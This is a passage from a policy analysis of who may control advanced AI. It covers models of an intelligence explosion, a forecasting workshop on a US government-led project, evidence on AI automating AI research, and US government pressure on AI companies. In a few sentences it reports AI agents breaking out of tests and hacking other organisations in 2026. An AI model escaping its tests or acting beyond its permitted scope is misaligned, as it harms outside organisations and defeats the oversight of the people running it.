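These shares depend heavily on the ranges, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs included an intelligence explosion by assumption. Those runs made up 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a hundredfold gap. Roughly 78 per cent of the runs with an intelligence explosion therefore ended in extreme dominance, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of those without one. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion unlikely should expect extreme dominance far less often than the headline results suggest.

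Without an intelligence explosion, almost all the hundredfold gaps came from reinvestment in hardware. Only two came from learning and adoption alone, because hardware usually ran short before learning and adoption had gone far.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do after the leader's income had reached five times its own. In one strategy, the follower restricted the leader's chips, supply chains and ability to expand. At medium strength, this prevented a hundredfold gap within 20 years in 68 per cent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6 per cent of cases with one. Limiting the leader's sales to other countries prevented it in 15 per cent of cases without an explosion and under 1 per cent with one. The two figures for cases without an explosion each come from only about 80 runs. Acting earlier often helped more than acting more forcefully.

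These tests do not show how well today's American export controls work, because the US is the leader and is using them to hold back a follower. In the model, such controls would widen the hardware gap and might make the follower catch up more slowly.

### When being first would matter

Under RAND's model, the players in Two Moonshots should focus less on who will reach AGI first and more on whether the leading country's AI is speeding up its own improvement and whether use of that AI is paying for more hardware. A country that trained AGI first but kept it in a laboratory would learn little from deployment. It could still extend its lead if it used the AGI to automate research, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027.

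A country that reached AGI a few months later might overtake the first if it used the technology much more widely. The model can't show such a reversal becoming a new race, because it fixes the leader's advantages at the start, but its equations show why adoption matters. China's emphasis on practical use therefore looks less like a decision to come second. China would still need enough chips to run AI throughout its economy, and the model suggests that a shortage would hurt it more each year if American companies kept reinvesting their earnings.

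The shrinking gap between released American and Chinese models suggests that catch-up has so far outweighed any self-reinforcing advantage from leading. That could change quickly once AI does most of the research. Sytsma also assumes that AGI can replace any worker and does what its owners want. If developers cannot control it, the country that deploys it first and most widely may be the first harmed.

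## A forecasting workshop on whether the US government builds it first

RAND did not assign probabilities to its eight futures. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked 11 people how likely it was that a project led by the US government would build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that someone in the US builds such a system by 2035. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025) reports a group forecast of 34 per cent. By December 2026 that figure looked somewhat high, because the threshold might be only a few years away and the government had not started a project.

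### What would count as a government-led project

The workshop defined AIR-10 as a system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at finding better algorithms and model designs. The definition excludes gains in designing chips or engineering large training runs. To test a candidate, researchers could randomly assign some teams to work for ten weeks without any AI made after 2022, and others to work for one week with the candidate. Judges would then compare the results without knowing which team produced them. If nobody ran this experiment, a panel of experts would have to decide whether the candidate qualified. AIR-10 roughly matches a progress multiplier of 10 in AI 2027.

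A project is government-led only if the US government does two things:

1. It decides whether and when to start and stop developing the model.
2. It acquires the finished model, and so decides how to use its own copy.

An arrangement fails the second part of the test if the White House receives daily reports on a company's training run and can halt it, but never obtains the model. It fails the first part if a law makes companies hand over a copy of any militarily important model, but officials have no say over training. A company under both arrangements could pass, even if it did all the research on its own chips and kept a copy of the model. The test is therefore strict about government authority but doesn't require public money or government scientists.

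### How the workshop reached its numbers

Anderson-Samways and Delaney used the IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see each other's reasoning and then revise. The original Delphi method pushes experts towards consensus, while IDEA lets them keep disagreeing and averages their answers.

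Eleven people took part in the workshop, out of 26 invited from a list of 82 candidates. Six were professional forecasters. The other five were experts on US AI policy whose combined experience included the Defense Department, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two large AI companies.

The online session lasted three hours. After training in estimating uncertainty, participants privately gave a probability, a 90 per cent interval and their reasons for each question. They then saw everyone else's answers under pseudonyms, studied data on past technologies, discussed their disagreements and made final forecasts.

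Participants imagined an ideal forecaster who had all the available information and interpreted it perfectly, then gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure would contain that forecaster's probability. The average range for the main question was 11 to 61 per cent, so participants thought that better information could show a government project to be either unlikely or more likely than not.

The forecasters' average was 28 per cent and the experts' was 40 per cent. Skilled forecasters have beaten subject experts on questions that resolve within a year, which is some reason to lean towards the lower figure. But there is little evidence on whether they also do better on questions that take a decade to resolve.

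### Which form a project might take

Participants also divided the 34 per cent among five forms of government project.

| Form | Probability | What happens | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | 14% | The government coordinates two or more laboratories | It need not pick a winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
| Private contractor | 9% | One company agrees to build the system under contract | The company gets funding and some legal protection | The government must pick a winner |
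| Government laboratory | 4% | One government laboratory does the whole job | The government could ban private AGI research and hire the staff | Its laboratories are far behind in talent and compute |
| Nationalisation | 4% | A company begins and a government laboratory finishes | A disaster could call for drastic action | Officials may not recognise an important training run until it ends |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | The government forces one company to build the system | A rival's breakthrough could demand a fast response | Companies are already trying to build it |

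The consortium leads partly because it is defined broadly, as any project with two or more laboratories, whether or not they joined willingly. If the president forced several companies to merge, the result would probably count as one. The combined 7 per cent for nationalisation and legal compulsion therefore understates how likely participants thought coercion was.

If the government did lead a project, participants gave the military or an intelligence agency a 46 per cent chance of controlling it. The overall probability of a military or intelligence project is therefore about 16 per cent (0.34 × 0.46), which leaves about 18 per cent for a civilian project, perhaps under the Energy Department.

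Four participants argued that national security would be the main reason for the project, so a security agency would probably run it. The Defense Department also has a large budget with support from both parties. But the Energy Department has more high-performance computers, and a military project might exclude the many foreign researchers at leading companies. The military share averaged 77 per cent in the historical cases that Anderson-Samways and Delaney collected, but they calculated this too late to show participants. Using that share would raise the overall probability to 26 per cent.

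### What 35 past technologies suggest

The historical data covered 35 American innovations. Anderson-Samways and Delaney judged whether each one would have passed their two-part test and grouped them into five classes that resemble AIR-10 in some way.

| Class | Government-led share | Why the class may be relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Past AI developments | 23% | Private companies may keep the lead they have |
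| General-purpose technologies | 40% | AIR-10 would affect many industries, which attracts private money |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% | AIR-10 could do both good and harm, so it interests states and companies |
| Ambitious science and engineering | 63% | Difficult projects with uncertain returns put off investors |
| Megaprojects | 78% | Governments can afford what single companies cannot |

The simple average of these shares is 52 per cent. Participants also had an interactive tool, which gives 59 per cent when all five classes have equal weight. The tool uses linear regression to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the chance of a government-led project, then combines these effects to make a prediction for AIR-10. Its 90 per cent interval is wide, from 21 to 88 per cent, as one would expect with so few cases. The 78 per cent share for megaprojects could mean seven out of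 nine, in which case reclassifying one project would change it by 11 points. Some innovations must also appear in more than one class, because the smallest groups that could produce these five percentages add up to 42.

Equal weighting implies that the atomic age is as good a guide to AI as AI's own history. Giving past AI four-fifths of the weight and megaprojects one-fifth yields 0.8 × 23 + 0.2 × 78 = 34 per cent, the same as the workshop's figure. There is no sign that any participant did this sum, but their reasons also support giving past AI more weight. They knew that private companies led the field and that the government's laboratories were far behind, and one said that government-led technology projects had become rarer since the Cold War.

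Even so, eight of the 11 said the data had made them raise their answer to the main question, and those who named a class mentioned megaprojects most often. That class is a worse guide now than it was in 2025, because it includes projects that cost more than 0.1 per cent of GDP, about $30 billion a year today, and OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 alone exceeds that.

### Why participants disagreed

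The main argument for a government project was national security. Three participants thought the government would be more likely to step in if China seemed close to matching or overtaking the US. One also pointed to the government's long record of backing risky technology.

Participants gave more reasons against the US government building transformative AI first. Four expected the government to prefer a supporting role, for instance because it favours markets or lacks expertise of its own. Four thought AIR-10 might arrive before a slow-moving government could organise a project. Three expected the government to acquire an important system only after a company had built it. One doubted that Congress would spend enough to compete with the leading companies, although a serious security shock could quickly change that.

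Much of the disagreement is about timing, since several of these arguments can be true together. A government that prefers private development today might still want control after a Chinese breakthrough or a disaster. Whether it then leads the first AIR-10 project depends on how early the shock comes. The 2028 and 2032 elections add uncertainty, because a new president could reverse the last one's policy.

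### How much the forecast can bear

With only eleven people in the group, one person answering 90 per cent instead of 50 would have raised the average by almost four points. Three other ways of combining the answers gave broadly similar results, but no statistical method can add views that nobody in the group held.

Three hours of discussion changed few minds and revealed no fact that could settle the question. Participants' first answers explained 90 per cent of the variation in their final ones (R² = 0.9), and the average interval widened slightly, from 48.9 to 50.1 percentage points. Participants may have already considered the main arguments, or they may have been reluctant to abandon their first number.

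The strict definition matters most to anyone who wants to know who will control transformative AI. If a company builds AIR-10 in March and the government seizes it in April, the project does not count as government-led, and neither does a later government project that builds something much more powerful. The 34 per cent forecast covers only who directs the initial development of AIR-10, so the chance that the government eventually controls a transformative system must be higher.

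The 34 per cent forecast is also conditional on AIR-10 arriving in the US by 2035. If the chance of that is 70 per cent, the overall probability that the US government leads the first AIR-10 project by 2035 is 0.7 × 0.34 ≈ 24 per cent.

### What Metaculus and Kalshi forecast

Anderson-Samways and Delaney compared their result with a much lower figure from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. At the time, Metaculus gave a 13 per cent chance that a government project would develop the first transformative AI. The Metaculus question closest to this forecast appears to be *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023). In July 2025 it showed 15 per cent for a government and 76 per cent for a for-profit company. The probabilities for all the answers added up to 106 per cent, so the difference between 13 and 15 per cent means little.

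Forecasts on a similar question about AGI have hardly changed. Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021) asks whether that group will be part of a government project. Users put the chance at 10 per cent in early 2025 and 11 per cent in the second half of 2026. In that later period, Metaculus put the chance of a for-profit developer at 87 per cent.

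The Metaculus questions include governments outside the US, which should make the forecasts higher than the workshop's. They are lower, so the gap between the two groups is probably larger than it looks. Part of the gap may come from the historical data, which Metaculus users did not necessarily consult. More people forecast on Metaculus, 97 for the AGI question, but they may have spent only minutes on it, and the question may not resolve for decades.

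Other forecasts estimate the chance that the government takes control of an AI company, whether or not that company is the first to build transformative AI. In November 2025, Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) gave a 20 per cent chance of this happening before 2029. By June 2026 the forecast had risen to 23 per cent. On Kalshi, where traders bet real money, the price of a similar contract running to the end of 2029 implied a 37 per cent chance in March, according to PredictMarketCap. In June it implied 40 per cent, but Octagon AI counted only 419 contracts ever traded. At 40 cents each, those would have cost less than $170 in total, so the price is weak evidence of what informed investors believe.

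Another Metaculus question makes the site's forecasts harder to interpret. The median answer to *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (2020) was June 2027 in July 2025 and February 2028 about a year later. The site's median date for the first general AI system was November 2030. Together, the forecasts imply that a large national project will probably begin more than two years before AGI, but that a company will still almost certainly build AGI first. Both could be true if the project mostly funds companies or starts too far behind them. The combination may also result from different users answering different questions.

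### How close AI research is to a tenfold speed-up

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model, Claude, carries out. The paper uses a scale on which AI's role runs from none, through assisting, collaborating and leading, to full autonomy.

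Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, messages and documents and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. Because Anthropic used its own product to assess that product, the trend is more informative than the exact percentage.

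The share of work Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Suppose that 26 per cent took no time and people did the rest at their old pace. If the shares measure time, research would go only 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. If Claude's help also doubled the speed of the remaining work, research would go 2.7 times as fast. A tenfold speedup would require the remaining 74 per cent to go 7.4 times as fast.

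Because staff have to wait for experiments however fast they work, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that they would need to work about five times as fast to double overall AI progress. Anthropic had suggested that doubling it would take about ten times the productivity gain it was then observing, which Redwood Research thought far too pessimistic. The two disagree about how much extra labour helps when compute is limited, and the answer partly determines how soon AIR-10 arrives.

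Research also depends on choosing the right experiments. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice held up in 51 per cent of cases in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Better judgement matters for AIR-10 because it saves compute as well as staff time.

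Google reported less progress. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) added that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer them or contribute.

The head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a more dramatic account in an interview on 29 November. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. He gave no figure for its contribution. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models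 between 13 October and 18 November. But they were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, so the pace of releases is weak evidence about the pace of research. The October report is the better guide, though it may already be slightly out of date.

OpenAI published evidence about its results on 22 November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any refinement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

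This does not mean that OpenAI's researchers work seven times as fast, since a single good idea, better data or more compute can also lower the loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the pace of progress on its index of AI abilities nearly doubled in April 2024, around when companies began to focus on models that reason step by step. AI was doing much less of the research then. Still, a change as large as OpenAI's deserves more weight than staff impressions of their own productivity.

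None of these companies has reported anything close to a tenfold speed-up. But in six months, the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose from almost none to a quarter, and OpenAI thinks AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. AIR-10 could plausibly arrive within two or three years, well before the workshop's limit of 2035.

### Whether a short runway rules out a government project

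The sooner transformative AI arrives, the fewer chances the government has to act. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that it launches a project that could pass the two-part test. The chance that it has launched one is 19 per cent after two years and 61 per cent after nine, though the project would still have to finish first.

The time a government project needs depends on its form. A government laboratory would have to recruit researchers and obtain chips, which could take years. Anderson-Samways and Delaney conclude that a project within the next few years would almost certainly rely on private talent, through a contractor or a consortium. Either could start quickly, because the companies already have the staff and equipment. In principle, the project would need only an agreement that gave officials control over the training schedule and a copy of the model.

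The US government would first have to notice that it was time to act. One participant said that AIR-10 was "not the attention-grabbing one" among possible thresholds, and expected companies to pass it without the government paying attention. Faster research inside a company looks much less alarming than a new weapon. As Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues, the best information about automated research stays inside the companies, so the government could be unprepared when it matters. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work within the company and monitor measures like its automation index. That would give officials earlier warning, provided other companies did the same.

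Fast progress could also frighten the government into acting sooner, though the AI break-ins of summer 2026 did not lead it to start a project. On balance, a government project is less likely if AIR-10 arrives soon. If someone puts the chance at 10 per cent if AIR-10 arrives by the end of 2028 and 34 per cent if it arrives later, and thinks the two periods are equally likely, their overall forecast should now be 22 per cent.

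The same short timeline makes a late government takeover more likely. A company that passed the threshold could make years of algorithmic progress in a few months, and officials might learn of it only when the results became hard to ignore. They could then demand a copy of the model or control over its successor.

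## How the US government has used its power over AI companies

The forecasting workshop asked whether the US government would lead the project that builds transformative AI first. Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, had argued that it would not need to, because it could gain control over AI companies through rules, contracts, security requirements and shareholdings. Events since November 2025 support their main prediction. The government has threatened AI companies, bargained with them and reportedly vetted their models, but has not taken one over. However, it has not moved steadily from mild measures to strong ones, and companies still decide what to train.

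### Why a takeover looked unlikely

Cheng and Katzke use "total nationalisation" only for full government ownership and control. They thought Aschenbrenner's national project was possible but not the most likely outcome.

The first is political. American policymakers generally credit private competition for the country's lead in AI, and since the 1980s they have tended to give private companies a larger role in many industries. A takeover would reverse that trend and might end the US lead.

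The second obstacle to seizing AI laboratories is legal and practical. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion in 2024 and were building their business plans around AI. Even seizing only their AI laboratories would damage the parent companies, and the government could expect massive legal resistance.

Third, the government can get most of what it wants without running the research itself. If officials fear that Chinese spies will steal a model, they can require security clearances and better-guarded data centres.

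Buying the companies would now cost much more than in 2024. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a share sale described a path to more than $2 trillion. At those valuations, the two would together cost at least $3.4 trillion, about twice the annual federal discretionary budget. The price matters less if the government compels the companies instead of buying shares. Cheng and Katzke's third reason is the strongest because it holds whether the government buys or compels.

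### The levers and their order

Cheng and Katzke list 13 sets of policy levers, each ranging from ordinary regulation to something close to government ownership. The table groups them and gives a mild and a severe example of each.

| Area | Mild lever | Severe lever |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Companies report key figures and incidents | Officials work permanently inside the company |
| Management | The government appoints advisers | The government chooses executives |
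| Joint work | A contract for a particular system | A federal agency absorbs the company's AI team |
| Training | Companies report large training runs | The government licenses or bans them |
| Customers and use | Companies disclose their main customers | A government agency is the only distributor |
| Compute | Companies report how many chips they have | The government takes over large clusters |
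| Staff and secrets | Key staff need security clearances | The government employs the staff and owns the research |
| Security | Companies report break-ins | A federal agency can switch a model off |
| Ownership | The government buys a minority stake | It buys the whole company |

The US government has used many of these powers in other industries. It stations inspectors at nuclear power plants. During the 2008 financial crisis, it appointed directors and executives at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and in 2009 it took a majority stake in General Motors.

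Cheng and Katzke give no timetable, but they expect officials to combine levers and choose more severe ones as national security fears grow, with total nationalisation as a last resort. They also expect the US government to avoid slowing American AI research unless rivals such as China agree to do the same, although it might restrict specific work with large risks and little advantage.

The theory is hard to test because it is so broad. If every new rule counted as soft nationalisation, almost any record would confirm the prediction. Some readers objected that contracts and reporting duties are ordinary government business, since most American industries are heavily regulated without being even softly nationalised. Cheng and Katzke's side of the discussion conceded that "soft nationalisation" describes many of the milder levers poorly. A stricter test is whether the government gained power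 over training, the finished model or its use, and whether its measures became more severe as it grew more alarmed.

### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, which it compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directed the Energy Department to build a platform linking the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI tools, for research in fields such as energy and materials.

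The platform can train specialised scientific models, but its purpose is to speed up science rather than build a general model that competes with Claude or GPT. The president used his authority over a federal department and its laboratories, and the order gave officials no say over when OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model and no right to a copy of it. The order could still help a later government project, because the laboratories will gain staff and experience in running large AI systems.

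### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic argued over how the armed forces could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Their contract was worth up to $200 million, less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised sales at the end of March, so threatening to cancel it put little financial pressure on the company.

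Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act. He reportedly suggested it would let him force Anthropic to hand over its technology on whatever terms the Pentagon wanted. This is a bold reading of the Act, and a court might well have had to decide whether it lets officials change the terms on which a company supplies its product.

Even if Hegseth had won in court, he would have gained a model and the freedom to use it, but not the power to start and stop training. That would have met only the second part of the forecasting workshop's two-part test for a government-led project.

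Hegseth did not use the Act. Instead, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which discourages defence contractors from using its products. Anthropic kept its veto over military use despite the threat and sued. By April, courts in California and Washington had issued different preliminary rulings. The government had shown that it could penalise a company for refusing, but it had also given up access to one of the strongest models available.

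In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model able to carry out cyberattacks at the level of elite state hackers, and officials reportedly discussed the Act again. In 2026 the administration instead restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, a measure that Cheng and Katzke list among limits on customers. This gave the government power over who could use a finished model without changing who owned it.

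### Equity stakes

Around the start of June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government should own half of each large AI company. On 5 June Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that making the public partners in the AI revolution "would be a beautiful thing". In *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, Lichtenberg (2026) attributes Trump's change of position partly to his own supporters, who had spent months attacking AI companies over lost jobs and concentrated power. Cheng and Katzke had expected national security to drive government control, but in this case the pressure came largely from voters worried about who would profit.

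The companies' position is less clear. In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a plan for leading AI companies to give 5 per cent of their equity to American sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic, although earlier reports had described preliminary talks with both Anthropic and OpenAI about shares or profits.

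Trump told TIME (2026) in an interview on 28 September that he would not nationalise the leading AI companies. When asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that he also pointed to the government's 10 per cent stake in Intel, which he said had made the government about $60 billion.

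At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would be worth about $70 billion, more than the company plans to spend on compute in 2026. It would give the government a share of future profits but little control. Cheng and Katzke expect only some influence even from stakes of 10 to 25 per cent, the smallest they consider. A "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions, would matter more than additional ordinary shares, but the reported offer does not mention one.

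Sanders's proposal is larger. Buying half of OpenAI and Anthropic would cost about $1.7 trillion at the valuations Basu reported, roughly a year's federal discretionary budget. The government could avoid the cost by requiring the companies to issue it new shares, but that would halve existing investors' stakes, and they would probably sue. If its shares carried full voting rights, the government could block decisions it disliked but would need another shareholder's support to impose its own.

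Ownership could also make the government a worse regulator. If officials delay a dangerous model, the company's shares may fall, which would lose the Treasury money. A government that hopes to repeat its gains from Intel therefore has a reason to allow the release.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-page accord. The signatories came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and Elon Musk signed as founder of xAI. Under the accord's main terms, each company promises strong internal controls, hires an independent auditor to check them and sets up a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

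The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and it says Congress might later turn its steps into law. Companies were already taking some of those steps. The same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology. In the TIME interview, he had warned companies seeking regulation that regulators "can put you out of business".

OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. Altman said the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". In September 2026 a chief executive held the power to decide whether to train or release a model, and a government-led project would have to take over that power.

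Trump then created a task force, led by the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy on AI. He called it the "Super Intelligence Force", after his preferred name for the technology. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that its other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff. The choice of leader suggests that the White House sees advanced AI largely as a security matter. But the task force's announced job is to coordinate agencies and consult companies and the public, and Trump did not announce any power for it to approve models.

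### Bills in Congress and Anthropic's draft

Congress could make AI companies' voluntary promises legally binding, but it had not done so by early December. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft Senate bill under negotiation in mid-September that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws.

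A coalition of consumer, child-protection and AI safety groups asked senators to have the government set binding standards and require independent audits, while leaving states free to pass stricter laws. By the end of the month the bipartisan talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators would introduce a joint bill before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). A Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, as *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported.

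On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web described its terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

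The draft would give officials a formal veto over a model's use, which they lack today, but the veto would be hard to exercise. Suppose a company's tests suggest a 5 per cent chance that a model would help someone make a biological weapon within two years. Officials might find that risk intolerable and still fail to persuade a judge that catastrophe was imminent. Such a strict standard protects companies from arbitrary orders, and Anthropic had reason to want that protection after its dispute with the Pentagon. It also leaves the company to decide in most cases where the evidence is uncertain.

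### The NSA and cryptography

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, has come closest to influencing what the companies research. In the months before December 2026, unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and the companies told the government. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked them to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

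*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives a similar account. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress. The models had not broken the encryption, but the companies thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked for a pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. It is unclear whether every company agreed.

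Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They also argued, apparently in response to the reported request, that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

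Three days later the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The accounts may differ over what counts as a pause, since an agency could ask a company to move sensitive work to a smaller team without considering that a slowdown. No report names a law that would have compelled the companies to agree. They probably cooperated because they too wanted to prevent theft, and because they wanted to stay on good terms with a powerful customer and regulator.

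On the day of the joint statement, Clayton called on the companies to act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the White House published his words alongside the companies' statement. The Accord had no penalties, but within ten weeks it had become useful as a public promise that officials could remind companies of.

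VandeHei's more important claim is that the NSA routinely examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". If this is true, the government already has an effective veto over some releases, which is more power than either Anthropic's bill or the accord would give it. The evidence is thin, because VandeHei names no model or legal authority and doesn't say whether a company has ever refused. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to challenge these decisions, because they may never hear about them.

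A request to pause cryptography research fits Cheng and Katzke's exception for work with large risks and little advantage, so it does not show that the US government is willing to slow AI as a whole.

### The argument over public control

Supporters of public control want both a share of the profits and power over the risks. Sanders's proposed 50 per cent stake would give the public both, at least on paper, while the reported 5 per cent stake would give it only a share of the profits.

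The case for more government power over AI risks grew stronger in 2026. Basu cites a New York Times investigation which found that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's agents hacked other organisations, which had no part in that decision. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that the public bears the costs of the race among developers. However, he proposed legal liability and regulation, neither of which requires government ownership.

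Adam Thierer argues the opposite in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. He uses "soft" nationalisation more narrowly than Cheng and Katzke, to mean equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. Thierer argues that markets reveal which technologies work by letting many firms try and fail. If the government partly owned AI companies, it would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, so political judgement would replace much of that process. He also warns of dangers to free speech.

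Thierer's argument is strongest against government stakes in one or two favoured companies. If the government held $70 billion of OpenAI's shares, OpenAI's competitors would have good reason to doubt that it would treat them fairly. Taking a fixed percentage of every leading company, as Altman reportedly suggested, would reduce favouritism among them but still favour them over newer firms. The argument is weaker against safety rules that apply to everyone. Thierer prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation to government ownership, so his position is closer to Pascal's than their opposing tones suggest.

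David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the September accord as a success. Basu quotes him as saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the same document but called it only "a start". An advantage of self-regulation is that the people with the most technical knowledge apply the rules and can change them quickly. But the accord sets no legal penalty for a company that skips an audit to release a model before its rivals, which companies will be most tempted to do when the race is close.

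### Which scenario fits so far

The table shows what each episode gave the government, or would have given it.

| Episode | Training | Finished model | Use | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Only its own scientific models | Only its own | Only its own | Spends public money |
| Pentagon dispute | No | Threatened to take it | Threatened to set the terms | Stopped buying |
| Equity proposals | No, at 5 per cent | No | No, at 5 per cent | A share of profits, if agreed |
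| White House accord | No | No | No, only promises of audits | No |
| Anthropic's bill | No | No | A veto through the courts, if passed | No |
| NSA's requests and reviews | Perhaps a pause in one field | No known right to a copy | Reportedly blocks some releases | No |

The US government's actions fit an early and fairly mild form of soft nationalisation, in which companies run the research and the government increasingly influences who may use the results. They also resemble the early months of 2027 in *AI 2027*, when the president leaves the leading company in private hands but gives security officials a larger role. They are much less like the merger of the leading companies that Aschenbrenner describes, and none amounts to a government-led project.

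Cheng and Katzke were less accurate about the order of events. The government made its most coercive threat early in the year, over a contract dispute. A voluntary accord followed the more alarming events of the summer, and by late September Trump was having dinner with the head of the company his administration had tried to punish. Government pressure has depended on the level of danger, but also on personal relations, elections and bargaining, so it can weaken as well as grow.

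If the NSA can reliably stop a release through its secret reviews, soft nationalisation has gone much further than the public measures suggest. Even then, this power would not cover a company's own use of the model.

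## Proposals for a single, allied or investor-owned project

The US government has gained influence over AI companies piecemeal, through individual disputes and agreements. Several researchers have instead asked how AGI projects ought to be organised, which requires them to spell out who would decide what. A single Western project would be dangerous unless its designers found checks that still worked once the project had AGI. An allied project could have stronger checks but might take too long to set up. Opening AI companies to investors worldwide would be quicker, but most shareholders would have little control.

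### Whether to merge the Western projects

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined what would change if Western governments merged all frontier development into one project. This would be an extreme case of what RAND calls centralisation. Forethought argued that nobody should be confident a merger would be good. Its best guess was that a merger would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate too much power.

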